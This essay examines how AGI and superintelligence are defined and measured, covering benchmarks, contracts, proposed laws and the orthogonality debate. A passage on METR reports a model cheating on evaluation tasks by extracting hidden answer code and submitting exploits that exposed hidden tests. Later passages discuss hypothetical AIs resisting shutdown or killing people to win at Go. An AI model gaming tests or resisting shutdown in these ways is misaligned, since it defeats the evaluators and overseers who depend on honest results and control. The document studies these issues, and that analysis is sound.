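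Setting the human standard requires similar decisions. Morris and colleagues ask whether people should have tools. To find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, we would probably not compare it with a driver who had no modern safety equipment, because few people would be choosing between those two. But allowing tools raises the standard, and as the tools come to include AI, it may become unclear whether the standard represents the person's performance or the AI's.

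Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring systems. They thought a benchmark should include the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, and that testers should keep adding tasks to it. A single task that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that the system falls short. Showing that a system has reached a level is harder, because nobody can list every task. They expected the required pass rate to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, takes a first step toward a benchmark with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

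### How large a lead

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, objected that levels of this kind do not measure whether a system can improve itself. His scale is named after Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can extract. It scores a system on ten axes, including planning, memory and economic throughput, and adds a self-improvement coefficient, which measures how much capability the system gains per unit of resources it chooses to use. The levels run from AAI-0 (fixed automation) through AAI-4 (full AGI) to AAI-5 (superintelligence), where a system is better than humans at any task.

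Chojecki combines the axes by a weighted geometric mean, so a high score on one axis offsets a low score on another less than it would in an ordinary average. With two equally weighted axes, scores of 1 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of about 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.1. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) presents a stricter version of the index, in which a system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family.

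An index whose axes run from 0 to 1 is not well suited to measuring how far a machine surpasses people. If the top score represents an expert team's performance, a system that just matches the team and one that is vastly better both score 1. Measuring superintelligence therefore requires a separate comparison with humans.

The usual statistical test of whether a machine outperforms humans divides its average lead by the standard error, which measures how much that average would vary by chance across different samples of tasks. A result of 2 or more is a common threshold for ruling out luck. Suppose a machine leads humans by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.02 and the result is 0.5, well below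 the threshold. With 1,600 tasks, the standard error is 0.005 and the same lead gives a result of 2.

In the second case, we are more confident that the machine's tiny lead is real, but the machine is no better. With 160,000 tasks, a lead of 0.001 would pass. Testers who used only this ratio for AAI-5 could therefore certify a system as superintelligent when it was imperceptibly better than people, as long as they had enough tasks. To establish that it "greatly exceeds" people, they would also have to set a minimum lead and check that the machine's lead was above it by more than chance could explain.

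Averaging scores across tasks lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a claim that the machine is better than humans at every task needs a separate test of each task, with many attempts by the machine and by people who are good at it.

### One model, several scores

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Human testers collectively solved every game, though not every tester solved each one. The best AI systems scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

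According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model had scored either 62.7% or 99.9% by September, depending on the harness. The harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compressed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

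These figures are the best results from six settings that control how much the model reasons before it acts. With the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none. With the other harness, scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. Astra's ability to play the games apparently depended more on whether it could retain its earlier reasoning than on how long it reasoned.

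The right figure depends on the comparison. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models, because it gives every model the same minimal interface, and expects a future AGI to succeed under those conditions. The other harness seems at least as fair for comparing a model with people, since the human testers did not have to write down everything they wanted to remember. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built solvers for particular games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human testers had no similar tools.

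ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, so it was more efficient than the typical successful player. That is impressive, but to reach level 5 on Morris and colleagues' grid, it would have to beat the best player too.

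METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This was harder for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and elsewhere it included exploits in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

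| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, but METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Marking attempts that involved cheating as failures is sensible if the question is whether the model will do the job as instructed, but a model that cheated may still have been able to solve the task properly. Marking them as successes credits the model with solving problems it never solved, although finding the exploits took some skill. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite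 were designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few decisions about cheating could change the estimate substantially.

METR still believed, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly better than the best models of its time at software and research tasks. However, OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

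A test can also become too easy. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and describes the tier as saturated, meaning scores are at or near the maximum. A far better model could score at most two percentage points higher than Astra, so the tier can no longer distinguish the two models.

Unsolved problems do not have this ceiling, and OpenAI says Astra has already helped solve some long-standing ones. But they are hard to turn into a score because nobody knows in advance how difficult each one is, and a person who spent ten years on a different problem does not provide a baseline.

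### What the tests establish

Most of these tests use tasks with answers that a computer can check. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

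Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that relying on checkable tasks has made forecasts far too optimistic. He argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend would suggest. The length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence against treating a time horizon as the length of any job one could give an AI. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark results are wrong about the tasks they contain, because those tasks mostly had clear aims and complete information, unlike ordinary research.

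A genuine success in a test shows that a particular system can do a task under the stated conditions. A failure shows less, because the same system may succeed with a different harness. If ARC Prize had tested Astra only with the Standard harness, it would have been wrong to conclude from the 62.7% score that Astra could not solve the remaining games.

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they solved. Astra's results refuted this by showing that an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game with fixed rules and definite goals without needing more practice than people do. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

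## Definitions in law, contracts and public appeals

Genewein and colleagues could treat the exact boundary of superintelligence as unimportant because crossing it had no legal or financial consequences. In a contract or a criminal law, crossing the boundary can end a payment or send someone to prison, so drafters have practical reasons to include some things in the definition and leave out others.

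### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an unusual capability criterion because economically valuable work includes physical jobs such as fitting kitchens and driving buses. A system that outthinks everyone might still fail if it can't control a robot. It is less clear whether unpaid work, such as looking after a baby, counts. The charter also doesn't explain how to measure "most". If a system outperforms people in 60% of occupations, but those occupations employ only 30% of workers, it passes when "most" is measured by occupations but not when it is measured by workers.

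The definition appears in OpenAI's statement of its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Benefit is therefore part of the company's stated aim but not of its definition of AGI.

The definition of AGI also had commercial consequences. Microsoft, which began investing in OpenAI in 2019, gained rights to use its technology, but those rights did not extend to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so its judgement could end Microsoft's access to the most valuable systems. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

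Accountants can check a profit figure more easily than anyone can check a claim that a system can do most human work. But profit depends on prices and competition as well as on what the system can do. Suppose 500 million people each pay $20 a month for a system that costs $15 a month per person to run. The company makes a profit of $30 billion a year and reaches a total of $100 billion in just over three years. If a rival forces it to charge $16 from the start, it makes $6 billion a year from the same system and needs almost 17 years.

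The system is equally capable in both cases, but its users are better off in the second because together they save $24 billion a year. Profit can fall because more of the gain goes to users, so it is a poor proxy for benefit as well as for capability.

Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in October 2025, OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. A verified claim would have fewer consequences than before. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, and within weeks it announced that it would work towards "humanist superintelligence",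 its name for advanced AI in the service of people.

A panel is better than letting OpenAI decide alone, because OpenAI would keep more of its revenue after a positive verdict. But the companies did not explain in their announcement what test the panel would apply. If the panel uses the charter's definition, its members will have to decide what "most" means, and hundreds of millions of dollars or more may depend on their decision.

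### The Superintelligence Statement

In the same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a public appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, except that Bostrom does not specify whether the comparison is with all humans.

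The signatories would keep the prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably". Neither condition requires evidence of benefit. People might well refuse to support something they expected to do them no good, so the buy-in requirement gives expected benefit some influence. But the public can be wrong about what will help it. A superintelligence could also be safe, controllable and popular, yet be used mostly to help its owners win market share from one another.

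The statement gives no numbers for "broad" or "strong" and doesn't specify who would measure them. That is reasonable in an appeal, which needs many people to agree on a direction, but a court would need more detail.

### A proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

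*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders's bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The first part of the definition was originally much broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", which agrees with Stan's account of the bill itself.

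Under the earlier wording, human-level AGI would have been illegal. Another Senate bill, S. 2604, defines AGI in nearly the same words, as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", according to the text on the website Bill Sponsor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his plans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's wording would have covered a model that was already reaching customers.

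Under the later wording, a system that only equals people does not meet the first part of the definition, but it is unclear which people it should be compared with. A system at the median of skilled adults in every field, Morris and colleagues' Competent level, would outperform a typical adult in most fields, because most adults are not chemists or translators. A prosecutor could argue that it exceeds human performance, while its developer could point to thousands of experts in each field who do better. The change from "match" to "exceed" suggests that the sponsors did not mean to ban human-level AGI permanently, but the wording does not make it legally safe to build.

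The rest of the bill would stop most such systems anyway, at least for a while. It would pause work on advanced AI, which Stan reports that the sponsors define as systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, after which any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A human-level AGI built by current methods would almost certainly need that much training, so it would face a pause and then regulation, while a superintelligence would face a permanent ban. The threshold measures only the computation used to train a system and does not directly measure what the system can do.

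Under the second part of the bill's definition, a system qualifies if it could disempower humanity, even if it is worse than people at law, music and arithmetic. The wording of this part also changed. The early summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as examples of disempowerment, while the press release mentions only overthrowing it. The earlier wording was broader, because a system might undermine a government without causing a catastrophe, for example by forging official documents.

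This part is still a capability criterion, because it measures the harm a system could do, although it covers only one dangerous ability. It would apply to a system that had never harmed anyone, and a developer could not avoid it by showing that the system had saved a million lives.

Casar also emphasised a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for, which is a much weaker rule than a ban. If Roll Call's account is right, the ban could cover existing models, because a model that can bluff at poker can already deceive humans in some sense.

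Senator Josh Hawley introduced an earlier bill in September 2025 to create a federal testing programme. According to a summary by CongressDocket, its definition of artificial superintelligence requires long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. A system that outperformed humans but needed new instructions every hour might fail Hawley's definition and still meet the first part of Sanders and Casar's.

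### An executive order

On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434. The order, printed in full by Hindustan Times, requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. For now, the new term covers exactly the technologies defined as artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3).

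That law covers, roughly, machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. It does not require the systems to perform well. Wisconsin's dropout-prediction software would probably qualify as Super Intelligence, and so would a spam filter that misfiles legitimate email.

Trump chose the name for how it sounds. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him telling the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". In the order's opening section he gives another reason, that "Super Intelligence" better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". He also claims that frontier systems amplify human ingenuity and let Americans do what was previously impossible in science and medicine. These are at least partly claims about benefit, but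 he offers no measurements to support them, and a system can receive the name without fulfilling any of them.

The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because they use the same word. Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar answered that superintelligence could kill countless people. Common Dreams inferred that Trump did not know the word had a specialist meaning. He may not have, but he also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which suggests that he meant something more capable than everyday AI tools.

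The legal definition may change. The order gives the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities in the opening section. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), dated 2 November, the law firm Arnold & Porter was still advising companies to watch for the proposal. The firm notes that the order does not say whether anyone outside the government will see the proposal, and that only Congress can change the statute.

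A new definition could matter more than the new name because it could change which systems existing laws cover. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, it could exclude some systems that are now covered, while a broader one would add more. If the drafters limit "Super Intelligence" to frontier systems, federal agencies will need another name for everything else, because they have promised not to acknowledge "artificial intelligence". But a broad definition will not reflect the capabilities that Trump described.

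On the same day, the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which avoids this problem. Arnold & Porter explain that its controls and audits apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so nobody has to decide whether a given model is superintelligent.

### One system under every definition

The verdicts below concern a hypothetical system that is better than every human biologist at all of biology and equal to an average adult at every other cognitive task. It works through a computer and has no body. Whether it has helped anyone is unspecified.

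| Definition | What it measures | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (AGI) | Performance at economically valuable work | No, because most such work lies outside biology |
| Reported $100 billion test (AGI) | Money | Possibly, if its discoveries could earn enough |
| October 2025 contract (AGI) | The judgement of an expert panel | Probably not, but the panel has no published test |
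| Superintelligence Statement | Performance | No |
| Sanders and Casar's early summary, first part | Performance | Yes, if "human" means an average adult |
| Their bill as introduced, first part | Performance | No |
| Their bill as introduced, second part | Danger | Perhaps |
| Hawley's bill | Performance and autonomy | Probably not |
| Executive Order 14434 | Nothing beyond being AI, under a name chosen for its promise | Yes |

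The early summary gives the oddest result, because the system qualifies mainly by being average at nearly everything, and would still qualify if it knew no more biology than the average adult. Its extraordinary ability in biology matters more under the second part of the bill. It could probably design a terrible pathogen, but it would have only average skill at buying the materials, hiding the work and releasing the result. Whether it could "carry out" the destruction of humanity might depend on how much help a court assumed it could get. If the bill does ban the precursor characteristics, the system would be illegal either way, because it could help people design biological weapons.

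Casar said he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, and this system might be very good at them. Suppose it has already produced a vaccine that ended malaria. Its classification under the performance and danger tests would not change, and the executive order would still apply to it, as it does to a spam filter. The result of the profit test might change, but profit is not a reliable measure of the vaccine's benefit. The vaccine would count heavily toward that test if the owner sold it to rich travellers at a high price, but not at all if the owner supplied it at cost to the children who most needed it.

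None of these definitions requires measured benefit. Leaving it out makes sense for a ban, because the law has to apply before anyone builds the system, when its counterfactual effect cannot yet be measured. That reason applies less strongly to later approval. American drug regulators require evidence that a medicine works, as well as that it is safe, before a company may sell it. Sanders and Casar describe the rules that would end their pause as ensuring "safe and secure development and deployment", and neither their summary nor their press release mentions a requirement to show that an advanced system would benefit anyone.

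## Whether benefit belongs in the definition

Two large technology companies have chosen names for the AI they hope to build that refer to serving people. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced that Microsoft's AI division, which he runs, would pursue "humanist superintelligence". He starts from the usual idea of superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, and adds the condition that its advanced capabilities "always work for, in service of, people and humanity". He also wants the systems to address particular problems, mostly in a single domain, with real restrictions on what they do without human direction.

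These bounds lower the standard of capability. Suleyman describes "medical superintelligence" as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, and he expects it within a few years, citing Microsoft's results on difficult published cases. The word "medical" removes the requirement of general ability. Such a system might have no ability in contract law or plumbing, so it would not meet Bostrom's definition.

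A shorter announcement from the same day, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, describes humanist superintelligence as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". A designer can intend all this and fail. Because the announcement's wording covers only the design, a system that ended up harming people may still have been humanist superintelligence, though a bad example of it. The essay's wording excludes such a system because it also sets a requirement for the results. Even if a system does serve people, that is not quite the same as benefiting them, since a faithful servant may carry out an order that does his employer no good.

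In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone a superintelligence that helps them achieve their own goals. He does not define superintelligence. He contrasts his plan with one in which developers direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, and everyone else lives "on a dole of its output". "Personal" therefore refers to who directs the system. People who can pursue their own aims may well be better off, but one person's aims often conflict with another's. If two families want the same flat, one will still miss out even if both have a superintelligence.

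Both companies still use the word "superintelligence" without making benefit part of its meaning. Zuckerberg describes two futures with superintelligence and opposes one of them. Suleyman writes that superintelligence could be the best invention ever, but only if it puts human interests first, a condition he wouldn't need if superintelligence did so by definition.

### Russell's beneficial machines

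The computer scientist Stuart Russell would change what the field of AI tries to build. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) explains that researchers based their idea of machine intelligence on human rationality. They considered a machine intelligent, like a person, if we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell considers this a mistake because, although people get what they want when they achieve their own objectives, a machine that achieves its objectives may leave us with something we never wanted.

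His alternative, in slides hosted by TU Wien, is to call a machine beneficial to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve our objectives, whatever its own may be. The slides give the example of a social media algorithm whose objective is to maximize clicks. It can do this by learning what people want, or by changing people to make them more predictable. An algorithm that is better at getting clicks may do more of the second, which would make it less beneficial under his definition even though it is more intelligent under the old one.

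A beneficial machine can't observe our objectives directly, so it has to be uncertain about them and look for evidence in what we say and do. Russell argues that this uncertainty makes a machine easier to control. Suppose a household robot estimates that a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 10% chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it lets her decide, and she blocks the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A robot that aims only to satisfy her preferences therefore has a reason to leave its off switch within her reach, as long as it is uncertain about those preferences.

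The example assumes that the owner judges the plan correctly. If she chose wrongly 30% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7, and the robot would do better to act without asking. Russell counts human irrationality among the open problems. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might infer that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose.

Russell also asks whose objectives the machine should serve when people disagree, and whether it should serve the preferences a person had in 2022 or those she will have in 2035. The machine might also change her preferences to make them easier to satisfy. People might happily hand over the running of their civilisation and grow feeble. Russell's criterion is close to a desire theory of welfare, so it shares that theory's difficulty in deciding which desires count.

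Russell calls for "a change in the definition of AI itself", but he does not redefine superintelligence. He asks whether "provably beneficial, superintelligent AI" would bring a golden age, and answers that it might not. He needs both adjectives because "superintelligent", as he uses it, does not imply "beneficial". His definition of beneficial machines is a proposal about what to aim for, and BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* fairly presents it as what "we should have aimed for all along".

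### The case for leaving benefit out

The main argument against putting benefit into the definition has two premises:

1. People need a word for a system that far exceeds humans and may be dangerous.
2. High ability is compatible with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

It concludes that the word for high ability should not imply benefit.

The first premise is hard to deny. If superintelligence were beneficial by definition, the signatories of the Superintelligence Statement would be demanding a ban on something good, and they would need another name for what they fear. They could find one, so the premise shows only that we need some neutral word. The reason to keep "superintelligence" neutral is that several decades of writing already use it that way.

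The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill would be as useful to a system that wanted to count the grains of sand on a beach as to one that wanted to cure malaria.

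*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom closer to David Hume than to Derek Parfit and Peter Singer. Hume thought that skill in reasoning was compatible with any final end, while Parfit and Singer hope that it may lead to moral insight. Hume also thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If so, a machine could learn every moral truth without caring about any of them, which would support Bostrom's view. But Bostrom says his view does not depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate an agent, its other desires might be stronger, or it might plan brilliantly without ever acquiring moral beliefs.

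He borrows an example from Parfit to separate intelligence from full rationality. A man cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, whereas Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, including ethics. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman Go program that works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and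 that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it would not also work out that some things matter more than Go.

If Müller and Cannon are right, Bostrom's capability criterion already includes something close to good aims. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a program whose goal is to win at Go could think about ethics as well as anyone and still have no reason to change that goal. It might see that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the world's total happiness, and not care. It would judge any new goal by the one it already had, and giving up Go would usually mean winning fewer games.

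There are exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip-making AI adopts a new goal, and promise a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip-maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, separates two forms of the thesis to deal with such cases. The strong form holds that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. The weak form requires only that each pairing be possible in some environment, so examples that depend on a threat do not refute it.

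Häggström argues that ethical reflection would make every superintelligence good only if three contested claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his own reply is a little circular because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal.

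The third claim seems the least likely. A good con artist understands what kindness would require of him and uses this to win trust. Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who relies on moral insight without moral motivation has to argue that it is possible. That is fair, but a definition based on performance does not depend on whether it is possible. The definition can require a system to reason about ethics better than we do without requiring it to behave better.

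Even a system that acted on the true morality might not benefit us, so showing that a superintelligence would be ethical is not enough to show that it would be beneficial. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if morality required the greatest possible amount of pleasure. A superintelligence might then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. This would kill us all, because human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Müller and Cannon also accept that human extinction could turn out to be ethically best.

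*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises another objection, based on how real minds develop. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. In evolved creatures the two are linked, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But these values serve the organism and need not benefit others, just as a wolf's values don't benefit the sheep it hunts.

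Language models might absorb human values along with everything else in human writing. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on these models, finds that larger models generally align more closely with desirable human values, but that a model can display different values when a prompt gives it a different profile. The same model, with the same abilities, can therefore express several sets of values, which is roughly what the orthogonality thesis predicts. Answers to a questionnaire are also weak evidence of the goals a system would pursue if it had the power.

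*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the more modest objection that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it as though it showed what is likely. This is a good objection to anyone who infers from the thesis alone that a superintelligence will probably be hostile, because Bostrom's graph doesn't show how often developers will end up at each point. But a definition has to cover possible systems as well as probable ones, so the objection doesn't weaken the argument about how to define "superintelligence".

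That argument would hold even if the orthogonality thesis were false. Suppose researchers found that every sufficiently intelligent mind becomes kind. They could report this as a discovery only if "intelligent" did not already mean "kind", just as "exercise is good for you" is informative only because "exercise" does not mean "activity that is good for you". Whether the thesis is true matters far more to the choice of aim. If sufficient intelligence did make every mind kind, developers could pursue capability alone and expect good behaviour to follow.

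### True by definition

Suppose a company sells a tutoring program under the name "humanist superintelligence", and a parent asks whether humanist superintelligence is good for children. As Suleyman's essay words it, the answer is yes by definition, so she learns nothing about the program. She needs to ask whether the program meets that definition, and nobody can know that until children have used it for some time.

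Many useful words imply success. "Cure" is one, and it misleads nobody as long as doctors wait for the trial results before using it. But a product or a research programme needs a name before anyone knows how it will turn out. Suleyman himself asks how we can know for sure that superintelligence will do much more good than harm, and who should judge. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about how to guarantee its safety.

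The philosopher Charles Stevenson described a related problem in 1938. He thought many words have an emotive meaning, such as praise or blame, as well as a descriptive one. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but keeps the emotive one, to redirect people's attitudes. In his example, which CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells, two people discuss a friend. One says the friend lacks culture, because he has little education and makes few literary references. The other replies that he is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a deeper culture than many people. The second speaker has attached the admiration that "culture" attracts to different qualities.

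Someone who claimed that only AI which serves people is "true" superintelligence would be doing the same thing. Suleyman mostly avoids this because he puts his condition in a separate adjective. "Medical superintelligence" is closer to Stevenson's example, since it applies an impressive word to expert-level performance in a single field. Stevenson used the term "persuasive quasi-definition" for the converse, which is changing a term's emotional force without changing what it describes. Executive Order 14434 comes close to this by giving the technologies already called AI a grander name.

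A persuasive definition isn't necessarily bad. The second speaker may be right that imagination matters more than literary references. But he should argue for that directly, because someone who accepts his definition may change her mind about the friend without hearing any reason to.

### The case for putting benefit in

Capability criteria also carry emotional force, which is relevant to how "superintelligence" should be defined. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that AI developers define "intelligence" in ways that suit benchmarks or sales, while benefiting from the word's positive associations. If "superintelligence" means only extreme performance, a company that achieves it also gets the praise the word implies, whether or not anyone is better off.

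The choice of name may also affect where money and effort go. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt goals with too little merit. For example, researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring reputation and funding, even though benchmarks often reflect real use poorly. If the most prestigious name in the field belonged to systems that improved people's lives, researchers and investors would presumably try harder to build them, though it is hard to say how much difference the name would make. Companies would probably still spend heavily on extremely capable systems under a less prestigious name, because they expect to sell them.

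Defenders of a benefit criterion can also argue that we are free to change definitions. In her method of ameliorative analysis, the philosopher Sally Haslanger asks what we want a concept for and which definition would best serve that purpose, even if it departs from ordinary usage. Her best-known proposal, from 2000, defines women partly by their subordinate position in society, because she wanted a concept that would help people recognise and fight this injustice. Critics have objected that her definition excludes women whom nobody subordinates.

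Haslanger's method allows us to ask whether the definition of superintelligence should include benefit, but the answer depends on the definition's purpose. A foundation that awards a prize for the best AI system of the year has good reason to define the winner by what it did for people. A government that wants to prevent a catastrophe needs a concept that covers harmful systems before they do any harm. Haslanger intended her own definition to make a harm easier to see, whereas a definition of superintelligence that excluded harmful systems would make their harm harder to see.

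Using a less flattering word would also be a simpler remedy for misplaced praise. If everyone wrote "extremely capable system" instead of "superintelligence", a high test score would sound less like a triumph, and we could still describe a dangerous system without contradiction. The worry about praise therefore gives us a reason to change the vocabulary, but little reason to make benefit part of the definition.

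### Three test cases

Three hypothetical systems illustrate the difference between capability and benefit. The first outperforms every expert at everything, but its owner uses it in a way that harms everyone. The second is a simple program that saves millions of lives by scheduling vaccine deliveries so that doses reach clinics before they spoil. The third is a superintelligent model that one government uses to find disease outbreaks and another uses to find dissidents.

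| | Does it far exceed humans at nearly everything? | Does it make people's lives better? | Does it do both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant but harmful system | Yes | No | No |
| Vaccine scheduler | No | Yes | No |
| Model used in two countries | Yes | In one country but not the other | In one country but not the other |

People most need the word "superintelligence" for a highly capable system that causes a disaster. If the definition required benefit, they would have to say that no superintelligence was involved. Suleyman puts the benefit in the adjective "humanist" instead, so he could say that the system was a superintelligence but not a humanist one, which is much clearer.

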